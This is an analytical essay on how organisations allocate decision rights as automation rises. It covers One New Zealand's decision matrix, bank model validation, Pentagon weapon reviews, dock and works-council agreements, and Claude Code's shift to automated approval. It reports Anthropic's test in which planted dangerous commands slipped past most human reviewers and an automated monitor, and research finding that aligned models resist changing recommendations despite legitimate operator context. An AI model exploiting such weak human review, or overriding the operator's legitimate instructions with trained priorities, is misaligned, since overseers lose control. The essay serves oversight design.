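Recent advice to companies is to classify a decision first and then work out who should make it. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, propose an "AI Decision Matrix" based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. They work with MIT CISR, an information systems research centre funded by its member companies. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open, and risk is how much harm a wrong answer does and how hard it is to reverse. Combining the two gives four types of decision. The table illustrates them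 with examples from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | How people and AI share the decision | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | Low | Low | People set the rules beforehand, AI acts, and a process owner watches for patterns | Picking the customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the risk limits and handle exceptions, and a risk owner can change the system | Upgrading a customer's plan |
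| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the problem together, and people monitor the results | Drafting ideas for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | Executives define the problem and own the results, and AI supplies analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

Sebastian and colleagues divide each decision into three parts: framing the problem, acting, and learning from the outcome. "Acting" covers both recommending an option and authorising it, which are separate steps in Fama and Jensen's four-step scheme. The matrix therefore has no separate place for ratifying a single case, the step that a raise usually removes. But it includes framing, which Fama and Jensen leave out. Somebody has to decide what the system should aim for and what it must never do, and a person can keep that job long after she has stopped approving cases.

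On the refund desk, handling a lost parcel would be routine, and making a large bank transfer would be consequential. A goodwill payment to an angry long-standing customer would be exploratory, since reasonable clerks would disagree and the sum is small. Rewriting the returns policy would be strategic.

Organisations don't always keep a person in the loop when the risk is high. The company One New Zealand lets AI agents upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets for them. It judged that clear limits make this safe enough, and that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it.

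The weak point is the sorting, because whoever classes a decision as routine has more or less approved its automation. The operations manager may call damaged-goods claims unambiguous because the written policy is clear, while the clerk knows that the photographs aren't. Decisions also move between categories, and a firm that sorted them only once, at the start, would miss the change. One New Zealand's marketing teams began by using agents to draft content, which was exploratory. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end, which Sebastian and colleagues class as strategic and say raises new questions about governance and accountability.

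### A named owner and a rule about prices

One New Zealand deploys an agent only if it has a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes. The owner monitors the agent's performance, tests its accuracy and improves it. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts. A finance leader working in the AI and data team developed that agent and managed it day to day, with help from engineers.

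This puts the decision close to people who understand the accounts, as Jensen and Meckling would want, and Sebastian and colleagues say it reduced coordination work and sped up progress. But the accountable owner and the developer both came from finance, and someone from another department would be more likely to notice a mistake that everybody in finance makes.

The company's business units define each use of AI, and a central team owns the data, architecture and delivery. Each project goes through a standard series of checks, and the company starts agents with small groups of customers before extending them to more. For routine work, the people who work most closely with the system can reduce their own control over it. Marketing teams, for example, review the customer lists an agent produces before a campaign starts, and may give the agent more autonomy as they gain confidence in it.

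One New Zealand's leaders kept one decision for themselves, which was that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. The company uses this rule to decide which customer interactions to automate and which to leave with a person. Leaders are well placed to set such a rule because they can judge the harm a wrong price would do without knowing how any agent works, and they can explain the rule in one sentence. Project owners then can't trade accurate prices for speed.

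An absolute rule also has a drawback. If people quote wrong prices more often than an agent would, keeping a person in the loop makes the error that the rule forbids more common. The rule doesn't specify who would have to show this, or to whom, before the company changed it.

None of this measures whether the matrix improves results. Sebastian and colleagues report that the campaign agent cut the time needed to pick an audience by 60% and that agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. These figures describe speed and volume, and they aren't compared with figures from a company that allocates decisions differently. The interviewees were mostly technology, data and governance chiefs and members of their teams, who have reason to think well of their own arrangements, and One New Zealand approved some of the material about itself. MIT CISR's own description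 of its continuing research, *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, calls the evidence on how to divide decision rights between agents and people limited, and lists changes in performance among the things still to study. The matrix is a sensible way to organise a discussion, but I wouldn't rely on it for more than that yet.

### Independent validation at US banks

Banks have had a formal version of the independent check for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on quantitative models, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by objective and informed people who can get it changed. The regulators held that this depends on the challengers'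 incentives, competence and influence. Incentives and competence are close to Jensen and Meckling's two considerations. Influence is a useful addition, because without it a validator can only give advice that the trading desk is free to ignore.

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents that three federal agencies withdrew on 17 April 2026, when they issued a replacement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, gives its outline. Applied to a model that scores card payments for fraud, the procedure would run roughly like this:

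1. The bank works out whether the guidance covers the tool. A "model" here is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The fraud score qualifies. A fixed rule that blocks every payment above $5,000 doesn't.
2. The developers build the model for a stated use and test it.
3. Validators examine its conceptual soundness, asking whether the method and its assumptions suit that use. A score that developers built on purchases in shops may not suit online payments.
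4. Validators carry out an outcomes analysis, which compares the scores with what happened. If the payments with the highest scores were mostly honest, the model fails here however elegant it is.
5. The bank monitors the model in use, since fraudsters change their methods.
6. Throughout, clear policies and roles settle who does what.

A bank that bought the score from a supplier still has to validate it. The guidance covers suppliers' products, so the bank can't treat the purchase as proof that somebody else has checked the score.

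The agencies' new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Each bank can now largely decide for itself how separate to keep its validators from its developers, and whether the validators can stop a model.

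The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC describes as novel and rapidly evolving. The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that other AI models are still covered. A bank might therefore start with a conventional fraud score that advises an analyst, then replace the analyst with an AI agent that reads the score, questions the customer and blocks the card. The guidance would cover the score but not the agent, although the agent does far more without a person. In April the agencies said they planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they go further, a bank that wants its agents independently validated has to set that requirement itself.

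### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US military's approval procedure depends on a weapon's level of automation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator picks the individual targets and the weapon only carries out the attack. Removing the operator's choice of target therefore raises the level of automation, and for most weapons three senior officials must approve that change twice.

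The steps below come from the January 2023 version of the directive. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, the president issued a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was therefore due in early September.

1. **Deciding whether the weapon needs senior review.** Semi-autonomous weapons don't. Nor do certain weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, crewed vehicles, or remotely piloted or autonomous craft against objects such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming, are exempt too.
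2. **Submission.** The head of the military department or agency that wants the weapon submits it for review. A standing working group supports the reviewers.
3. **Approval before formal development.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve.
4. **Approval before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place, and all three must approve again.
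5. **New review after a substantial change.** If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval, it goes through both approvals again.

The reviewers look at similar matters each time, but the standard of proof rises from a plan to a demonstration.

| Matter | Before development | Before fielding |
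| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgement over force | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed performance in such conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
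| Correction | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

A retailer could adapt this process by approving a refund agent once before paying for it and again before letting it issue refunds, with different evidence each time. It could also write down the scope of each approval. Extending an agent from lost parcels to damaged goods would then need a new approval, and nobody could present the change as a minor adjustment.

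A weapon can bypass the senior reviews through a waiver or an exemption. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them, so one signature can replace six. Exemptions may matter more often. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review when a military department asks it to, and a department that wants to avoid the review has an interest in reading the exemptions broadly. The directive calls for a written record of each decision to exempt a weapon, which a later investigator could consult.

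Congress has added some outside monitoring. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes laws that require the department to notify Congress of any waiver, explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public can't tell how well the review works. After the 2023 revision, the news site Breaking Defense examined an earlier Pentagon statement and concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for senior review or the department had waived the review for any that did. Later statements were more ambiguous, and in October of that year DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon still would not discuss which weapons it had reviewed. If a review has never refused a proposal, outsiders can't tell whether it has deterred bad ones or has never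 taken place.

### A fixed wait

An organisation can also delay a raise without giving anyone a new right to refuse it. The retailer could, for example, always wait two weeks after approving a raise before changing the setting.

A fixed wait is easy to check, and a sponsor can't shorten it by writing a persuasive proposal. It gives colleagues time to find a reason to object, but it helps only if somebody tests the system during the wait and somebody else has the right to act on what they find. On the refund desk, a clerk would have caught the 120 false claims during the wait only if the system had been running on real requests and the clerk had still been checking them. The company can also end a self-imposed wait whenever it wants.

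### The case against slow approval

Every procedure described so far takes time, and the strongest complaint about approval committees is that staff won't wait for them. The retailer's committee meets once a month and asks for another document each time. Meanwhile the refund queue grows, and a clerk starts pasting customers' letters into a public chatbot and copying out the answers. The committee's delays have led to an unofficial raise that it can't see, in which an untested system recommends refunds with no log and customers' details go to an outside company.

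The value of a review to the retailer depends heavily on whether staff wait for the result. Suppose the manager brings both proposals, the good one worth $2,000 a month and the bad one costing $1,800. If the retailer approves both at once, it gains $200 a month. If it spends three months on a review that correctly picks the good one, it gains nothing during the review and $2,000 a month afterwards, and is ahead overall before the end of the fourth month. This assumes that the desk carries on as before during the review. If clerks start using the system, or a worse one, without permission, the retailer bears the cost of the false claims as well as the delay.

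It is harder to establish whether slow committees cause unauthorised use. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, an untested proposal for recording who may decide what, cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that unmanaged AI agents are spreading faster than companies' arrangements for governing them. That is consistent with slow committees causing unauthorised use, but we would see the same thing in companies with no committee. Staff may also use unapproved tools because they are convenient, however quickly the committee works. I think the effect is plausible enough to plan for, but I have no good estimate of its size.

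Shariff also argues that AI agents move power struggles within organisations rather than removing them, and that leverage now belongs to whoever controls an agent's objectives and the limits of its permissions. If an engineer can change those limits alone, the committee's approval is a formality, however long it takes. The retailer should therefore make the technical permission depend on the approval, so that the system can't pay damaged-goods claims until the ratifier has released it.

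The same dispute is going on over weapons. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the president's memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the department would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted the judgement of commanders and operators. Those who want speed and those who want more review can both point to real harms, since delaying a weapon may also lead to deaths.

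Most of the procedures save time by reserving the slow route for the raises that need it. The banking agencies call their new approach risk-based. The Pentagon exempts some defensive weapons and doesn't repeat a review for a variant that an earlier approval covers. One New Zealand starts with small groups of customers, which limits the damage while it gathers evidence. The retailer could let the operations manager approve small, reversible raises on her own, such as automatic store credit below $20, and send everything else to the owner and the risk function.

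The manager shouldn't decide which raises count as small, because she could split a large raise into several small ones, or describe bank transfers as reversible because the firm can always ask for the money back. Someone in the risk function can classify a proposal in an afternoon, which is a short enough delay that few clerks would turn to a chatbot rather than wait.

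## Raises that come through defaults and habit

A risk function can only review a raise that somebody proposes. The level of automation can also rise without anyone in the organisation deciding to raise it, such as when a supplier changes its product's default setting, when staff stop reading what they approve, or when a system chooses which options a person sees. After such a change, the clerk's job description still gives her the final decision on refunds, and a register of the retailer's AI systems would look the same as before.

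### How automatic approval became the default in Claude Code

Claude Code, supplied by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a software developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer before every file change and every command, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" and introduced an alternative in March. In auto mode, an automated check reviews actions in the developer's place, and most of them go ahead. If the check blocks one, the agent tries another route or asks the developer, who now handles exceptions rather than every step.

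At first, customers had to choose auto mode in Claude Code. On Team plans, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Developers who had never picked a mode were switched to auto mode and shown a notice. Those who had picked another mode kept it, though they might see a one-time prompt offering the switch. The change did not affect developers whose administrator had fixed the setting.

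Enterprise customers, and developers who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, had to opt in at first. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change and planned to switch these customers over within about a month. In September, Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the default for Enterprise plans.

Enterprise customers now get automatic approval by default too. According to Anthropic's documentation in late November 2026, sessions that a developer opens in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. This applies from version 2.1.283, which came out before mid-October. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode, as do scripted runs with no developer present. Enterprises on older versions also keep manual approval,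 so their level of automation rises when they update the software.

On 22 October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed.

None of this was secret, but from August a Team administrator had to act to keep automatic approval out of the organisation, whereas in March it had stayed out by default. The clerk who goes to lunch at level 6 also allows automation by doing nothing, but the administrator's inaction determines how the software treats every later command.

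### Supplier, administrator and user

Three parties can change how much Claude Code does without asking.

| Party | Power to raise the level | Power to lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chooses the starting mode for customers who haven't set one | Can switch auto mode off from its own servers |
| Administrator | Can make auto mode the starting mode for the whole organisation | Can make manual the starting mode, or remove auto mode altogether |
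| Developer | Can switch a session to auto mode unless the administrator has removed it | Can switch back to manual at any time |

If an administrator sets manual as the starting mode, developers can still switch out of it with a keystroke. The administrator can prevent this only by removing auto mode. A firm whose policy requires a person to approve each command could therefore have manual as its default and still break that policy every day.

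The supplier is the only party that can raise the level for thousands of organisations at once. It also knows the most about how people use the product in general, which helps it choose a default that suits most of them. But it doesn't know which database's loss would hurt a particular customer most. The customer has that knowledge, which Jensen and Meckling would call specific. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but a single default can't identify which changes are high-stakes for each customer.

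Some users decide for themselves when to leave auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who turns it off when he works on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to manual review before Claude comments on a colleague's code. Both have to remember to switch. Forgetting the setting used to lose a developer some time, but now that auto mode is the default, it means that she misses a review.

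A supplier can also offer a raise that takes effect only after the customer makes a decision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a product that lets Claude approve pull requests (proposed changes to a team's shared code) where the team's policy allows it. The team has to decide which changes qualify before Claude approves any.

### Approval without reading

Many developers had raised the level of automation themselves before August. By June, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for commands, most of them very broad. At Gusto, fatigue with the prompts was pushing engineers towards skipping checks entirely. For these people, auto mode added an automated check where there had been none.

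Users who still saw the prompts approved 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. If 3% of the commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

Anthropic compares this with how people treat plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before starting. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they evidently still push back when they have something substantial to judge. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, and she is unlikely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap is therefore better evidence of where people find review worthwhile than of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

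The prompts also make it easy to stop approving each action. In the version that Anthropic documents, a request to run a command can include an option that approves the command and moves the session to auto mode. A developer who approves a plan can also choose to continue in auto mode. On the refund desk, the equivalent would be a button marked "Pay, and don't ask me again today". A clerk with a long queue would press it sooner or later, and her manager might never hear about it.

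### A planted command

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran.

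The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If a firm had required approval from both the person and the check, it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. In this test, the person added about half a percentage point to the check's catch rate, and 110 dangerous commands would still have passed both.

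The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue clearly matters, but shorter shifts or more breaks would solve only a small part of the problem, because testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it gains from the change. Developers can leave Claude working for longer on bigger tasks, and among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. The gap in the test results is so large that their direction is still hard to dismiss, but the exact size of the gap is less certain. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer looking after her company's live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check stopped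 harmless commands in the test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker. It looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But users chose which mode to use. If they tend to go back to manual review for dangerous work, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual review were the better safeguard.

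Other suppliers are moving the same way. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar mode in which an automated check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and the tool interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of conversations. These figures show how rarely the tool will interrupt a customer's developers, but not how many of the actions the check allowed should have been stopped.

Replacing a person with an automated check also removes a form of independence. Fama and Jensen wanted different people to propose a decision and to ratify it. In auto mode, a second model ratifies the agent's decisions, but by default it comes from the same supplier as the agent, so the two might misjudge the same situations. A customer worried about this can have its own staff review the finished work, as engineers at Nuro do with pull requests from overnight runs.

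### Whether experienced users have stopped supervising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows habit raising the level of automation. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so those who used automatic approval had chosen it themselves.

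Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. In its view, beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people have replaced step-by-step approval with a better kind of oversight.

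The figures fit that account, but they fit others too. Someone who has turned off the prompts can't refuse them, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if she paid no more attention than before. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default pushed beginners towards approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening, which may be reasonable if those turns needed no intervention.

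In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they do so to give context or corrections in only about 3% of their turns.

In the same study, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company treats this fall as good news and the rise among experienced customers as reassuring. Both readings may be right, but if so, a firm can't judge its oversight by whether interventions go up or down. It also needs to know what its people missed, which the study doesn't measure.

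People also supervise less where supervision is harder. On the simplest tasks sent through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of the agent's actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Watching becomes impractical too. The Nuro engineer told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions at once, and that one agent worked from ten at night until five in the morning. Someone who is asleep during a run like that can oversee it only by setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards.

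On the evidence so far, developers who stopped approving single commands probably lost little protection, because those approvals caught few dangerous commands. It is not yet known whether monitoring catches more. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and its later test with planted commands supports that. Approval may still be useful elsewhere. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests asking for approval less often, at points where the person has something to judge.

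The refund desk might ask the clerk to approve only large transfers and changes to the refund rules. But it should be more cautious than a software team about relying on later correction. Developers can test code before they release it, and according to the study, the shift may be slower where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. A customer whose claim the system wrongly refuses may shop elsewhere without ever complaining.

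### Authority through ranking and filtering

A person can read every word on the screen and still leave much of the decision to the system. Suppose 200 people apply for a job at the retailer, and software shows the manager only the ten applicants it rates highest. She interviews all ten and carefully chooses one, but the software has made 190 of the 199 rejections without anyone looking at those applications or signing anything. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' hiring study could see the applicants whom the test rated poorly and sometimes hired them, which a manager using this filter cannot do.

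Ranking can have the same effect without hiding anything. The refund system might sort 10,000 requests by how suspicious they look, and the clerk might have time to examine the top 300 before the rest go through. She is free to open any request. In practice, a false claim at position 4,000 gets paid because the system ranked it too low for her to reach.

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, gives similar examples of credit officers who accept a risk score and procurement directors who accept a ranked list of suppliers. It argues that they defer because they are short of time, the system gives them a clear answer, and disputing that answer means more work. The piece offers no measurements, but its explanation fits Aghion and Tirole's point that a boss who hasn't investigated will approve what an informed subordinate proposes.

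Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Control over such a system has three layers. The supplier trains the model towards certain values, the organisation writes the instructions and designs the workflow, and the user asks the questions. The organisation can adjust its own layer and the user's, but it can't loosen the constraints the supplier has trained into the model.

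Park turns this into a simple model. Suppose that, under neutral instructions, a system recommends refusing a certain kind of claim with probability p, where p is at least one half. The retailer's instructions can shift that probability, but only within a budget that depends mainly on the supplier's training. The model measures the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Just to bring the recommendation to even odds, the budget must be at least

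½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))].

This comes to 0.51 when p is 0.90, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. The more strongly the system favours one recommendation, the larger the budget the retailer needs to reverse it. If the retailer wants to be generous in December and the budget is too small, rewriting the instructions won't change the recommendation enough. The clerk would see a recommendation to refuse and might assume it reflected the December policy.

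Park tested whether such limits exist by giving several models 20 business scenarios with two options each. The models included Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which the supplier teaches a model values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, though outsiders can't compare them with their untrained versions. The scenarios were invented, and some rigidity is desirable, such as keeping a concern for physical safety under pressure. Still, a firm that buys a recommendation system also gets some of the supplier's priorities, and the firm's own managers sign off on the results.

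### Making a silent raise visible

The simplest protection against a changed default is to set the option explicitly, even if the choice matches the current default. In August, Claude Code customers kept their starting mode if their administrators had set it, while those relying on the old default got the new one. An organisation can then log each change of setting with the date, the class of decisions it affects and the person responsible. The log should also cover software updates, since Enterprise customers received the new default through one.

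It also needs to know who or what approved each action. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code's exported activity records did not include the permission mode or the automated check's verdict until 15 October, two months after the default changed on the first plans. The company added the verdict so that customers could tell the check's decisions from those of their own permission rules. On 21 October it added a separate record of each action that a safeguard had stopped or referred to the user, but it withdrew this feature on 27 October. A customer that relies on the supplier's logs to supervise its agents should therefore check after each update that the logs still contain what it needs.

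Ranking and filtering leave fewer traces, because the record of a decision usually starts with the person who signed it. The World Economic Forum piece recommends also recording what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default. The retailer could go further and give a clerk a random hundred of the claims that the system ranked low, without showing her the ranking. If she would have refused 15 of them, the ranking has been determining the outcome of claims that the retailer thought its staff were deciding.

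For ordinary approvals, the useful measure is how often reviewers disagree with the system, but a fall in disagreement is ambiguous. If the clerk refused 300 of the system's proposed payments in January and only 100 in June, either the system has improved or she has stopped reading them. The retailer can find out which by planting 50 false claims each month and blocking the payments behind the scenes. If she caught 40 in January and still catches 40 in June, the system has probably improved. If she now catches seven, which is roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the system is already close to approving refunds on its own, even if her job description still includes reviewing them.

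## Raises that need outside consent

If the retailer's clerk misses most of the planted false claims, her manager may decide to remove her button and let the system pay. In many firms nobody outside management would have to agree, but American dockworkers, German works councils and state regulators have a say over some raises. Their rights range from written notice of the change to a veto over it.

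### From a letter to a veto

Suppose the clerks have a union, and the retailer plans to remove their approval button in June. If the union has only a right to be told, the retailer must inform it but can go ahead regardless. If the union has a right to be consulted, the retailer must hear its case before deciding but needn't change anything. If it has a right to bargain over effects, it can negotiate redundancy pay, retraining or staffing, but the retailer still decides whether to remove the button. The union can block the removal only if it has a veto.

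A union's power over a raise in automation depends less on what its right is called than on what happens when the two sides disagree. If an arbitrator can overrule a veto after seven months, the union can delay the raise and win better terms, but it can't prevent it. A right to bargain over staffing, however, can work as a veto. If the system saves a retailer $3,000 a month and the union secures a new post to watch it at $3,500 a month, the retailer will leave the system off.

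### Two dock agreements

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts of the United States. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) represents those on the Pacific Coast. Their contracts with port employers start from nearly opposite positions on automation.

ILA members approved their current contract by a vote of nearly 99%, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025), and it runs until 30 September 2030. The text, which the employers' alliance USMX publishes, bars fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment for that whole period. An employer that wants other new technology must follow a procedure before buying it:

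1. The employer writes to the chairs of a joint committee, which has three members from each side, and to the local union branches. The letter covers the technology's effects on safety and productivity, the staff it needs, the new work it creates and the training.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate. The employer can demonstrate the technology during this time, normally for up to 30 days.
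3. If they fail to agree, the joint committee has 30 days to settle the open issues.
4. If the committee fails too, the issues go to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the arbitration, and the ruling is final.

The ILWU's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2022), which runs to 2028, bars the union from interfering with the employers' right to change working methods and use labour-saving devices.

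| | East and Gulf Coasts | Pacific Coast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before a major change | The employer gives notice and negotiates before buying | The employer makes every effort to discuss it with the union |
| During a dispute | The new technology waits | Work generally continues as the employer directs |
| Who decides | Joint committee, then an arbitrator | Joint committee, then the Coast Arbitrator |
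| Longest route to a ruling | 210 days plus the hearing | About nine days |
| Main penalty | $10,000 a day for using technology in breach of the contract | Loss of the right to introduce new technology, for an employer that gives the union's work to others |

An arbitrator makes the final decision on both coasts. The biggest difference is that, until then, an unanswered letter delays a new machine in New Jersey but not in California. Pacific dockworkers can refuse to keep working only if they believe in good faith that the work would put them in immediate danger or overload them.

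The East Coast ban is narrow because the contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", which puts the limit near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes cranes in Bayonne, New Jersey, that travel part of their route with no human input. Workers then lift and place the containers using video, so the employer can assign several cranes to one person. The contract sets a stricter limit for new yard cranes. An ILA operator must control the cargo's movement to and from ships and trucks, and the terminal needs at least one operator per crane whenever it serves both at once.

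The contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, although moving a driver from a cab to a desk doesn't in itself raise the level of automation. The union is protecting jobs and working conditions, which don't always depend on the level of automation.

For all other technology, the procedure is closer to bargaining over effects than to a veto. Fortune (2024) quotes a clause from the previous contract that held back semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections. The current clause allows new technology once the two sides agree or the procedure is complete, so an arbitrator's ruling can replace the union's consent. Minor technology that doesn't affect jobs or hours can skip the procedure, but only if the committee chairs from both sides agree that it is minor, so an employer can't avoid the rules just by calling a large raise minor.

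Pacific employers have more freedom over the machines than over the staff around them. In their contract, the union explicitly accepts that robots will replace some dockworkers, and in exchange it gets the work of maintaining the robots. An attached letter sets minimum numbers of mechanics: one for each ship-to-shore crane, a half for each automated stacking crane and a quarter for each automated vehicle. A terminal with 10 ship-to-shore cranes, 40 stacking cranes and 60 vehicles would need at least 45 mechanics across all its shifts. The contract is built around the employer's right to automate, but another letter gives the union a veto over one labour-saving device by banning machines that fit and remove the locks between containers.

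### German works councils

In Germany, a works council, which a workplace's employees elect, has rights under the Works Constitution Act. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide to the position in July, sets out how these apply to AI. The most relevant sections give the council quite different powers:

| Section | Type of right | What it means for AI |
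| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | To be told | The council can ask for documents throughout a project and bring in an expert at the employer's expense |
| 90 | To be told and consulted | The employer must explain a planned system early and discuss its effects on staff before rollout |
| 87(1) no. 6 | Consent | The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing a system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance |
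| 95 | Consent | The employer needs agreement on guidelines for selecting staff, for example for dismissal, including guidelines that AI helps to draw up |
| 111 and 112 | To be consulted and to bargain over effects | For a major operational change, the council can enforce a social plan to soften the effects on staff, but can't force a compromise on the change itself |

If the employer and the council can't agree on a matter that needs consent, a conciliation committee can decide in the council's place. The council's power is therefore a strong right to delay and negotiate. The council can ask a court to stop a rollout, or to suspend a system already in use, until the employer has gone through the process. But it can't demand that the employer introduce AI.

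The most important trigger, section 87(1) no. 6, applies when a system can monitor staff, regardless of how much it decides. Suppose the retailer's German branch gives clerks a tool that drafts replies to customers and records who used it and when. The tool decides nothing, but the employer could use those records to see how fast each clerk works, so the employer needs the council's agreement. In *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*, Keßenich expects the rule to cover almost every AI system an employer introduces.

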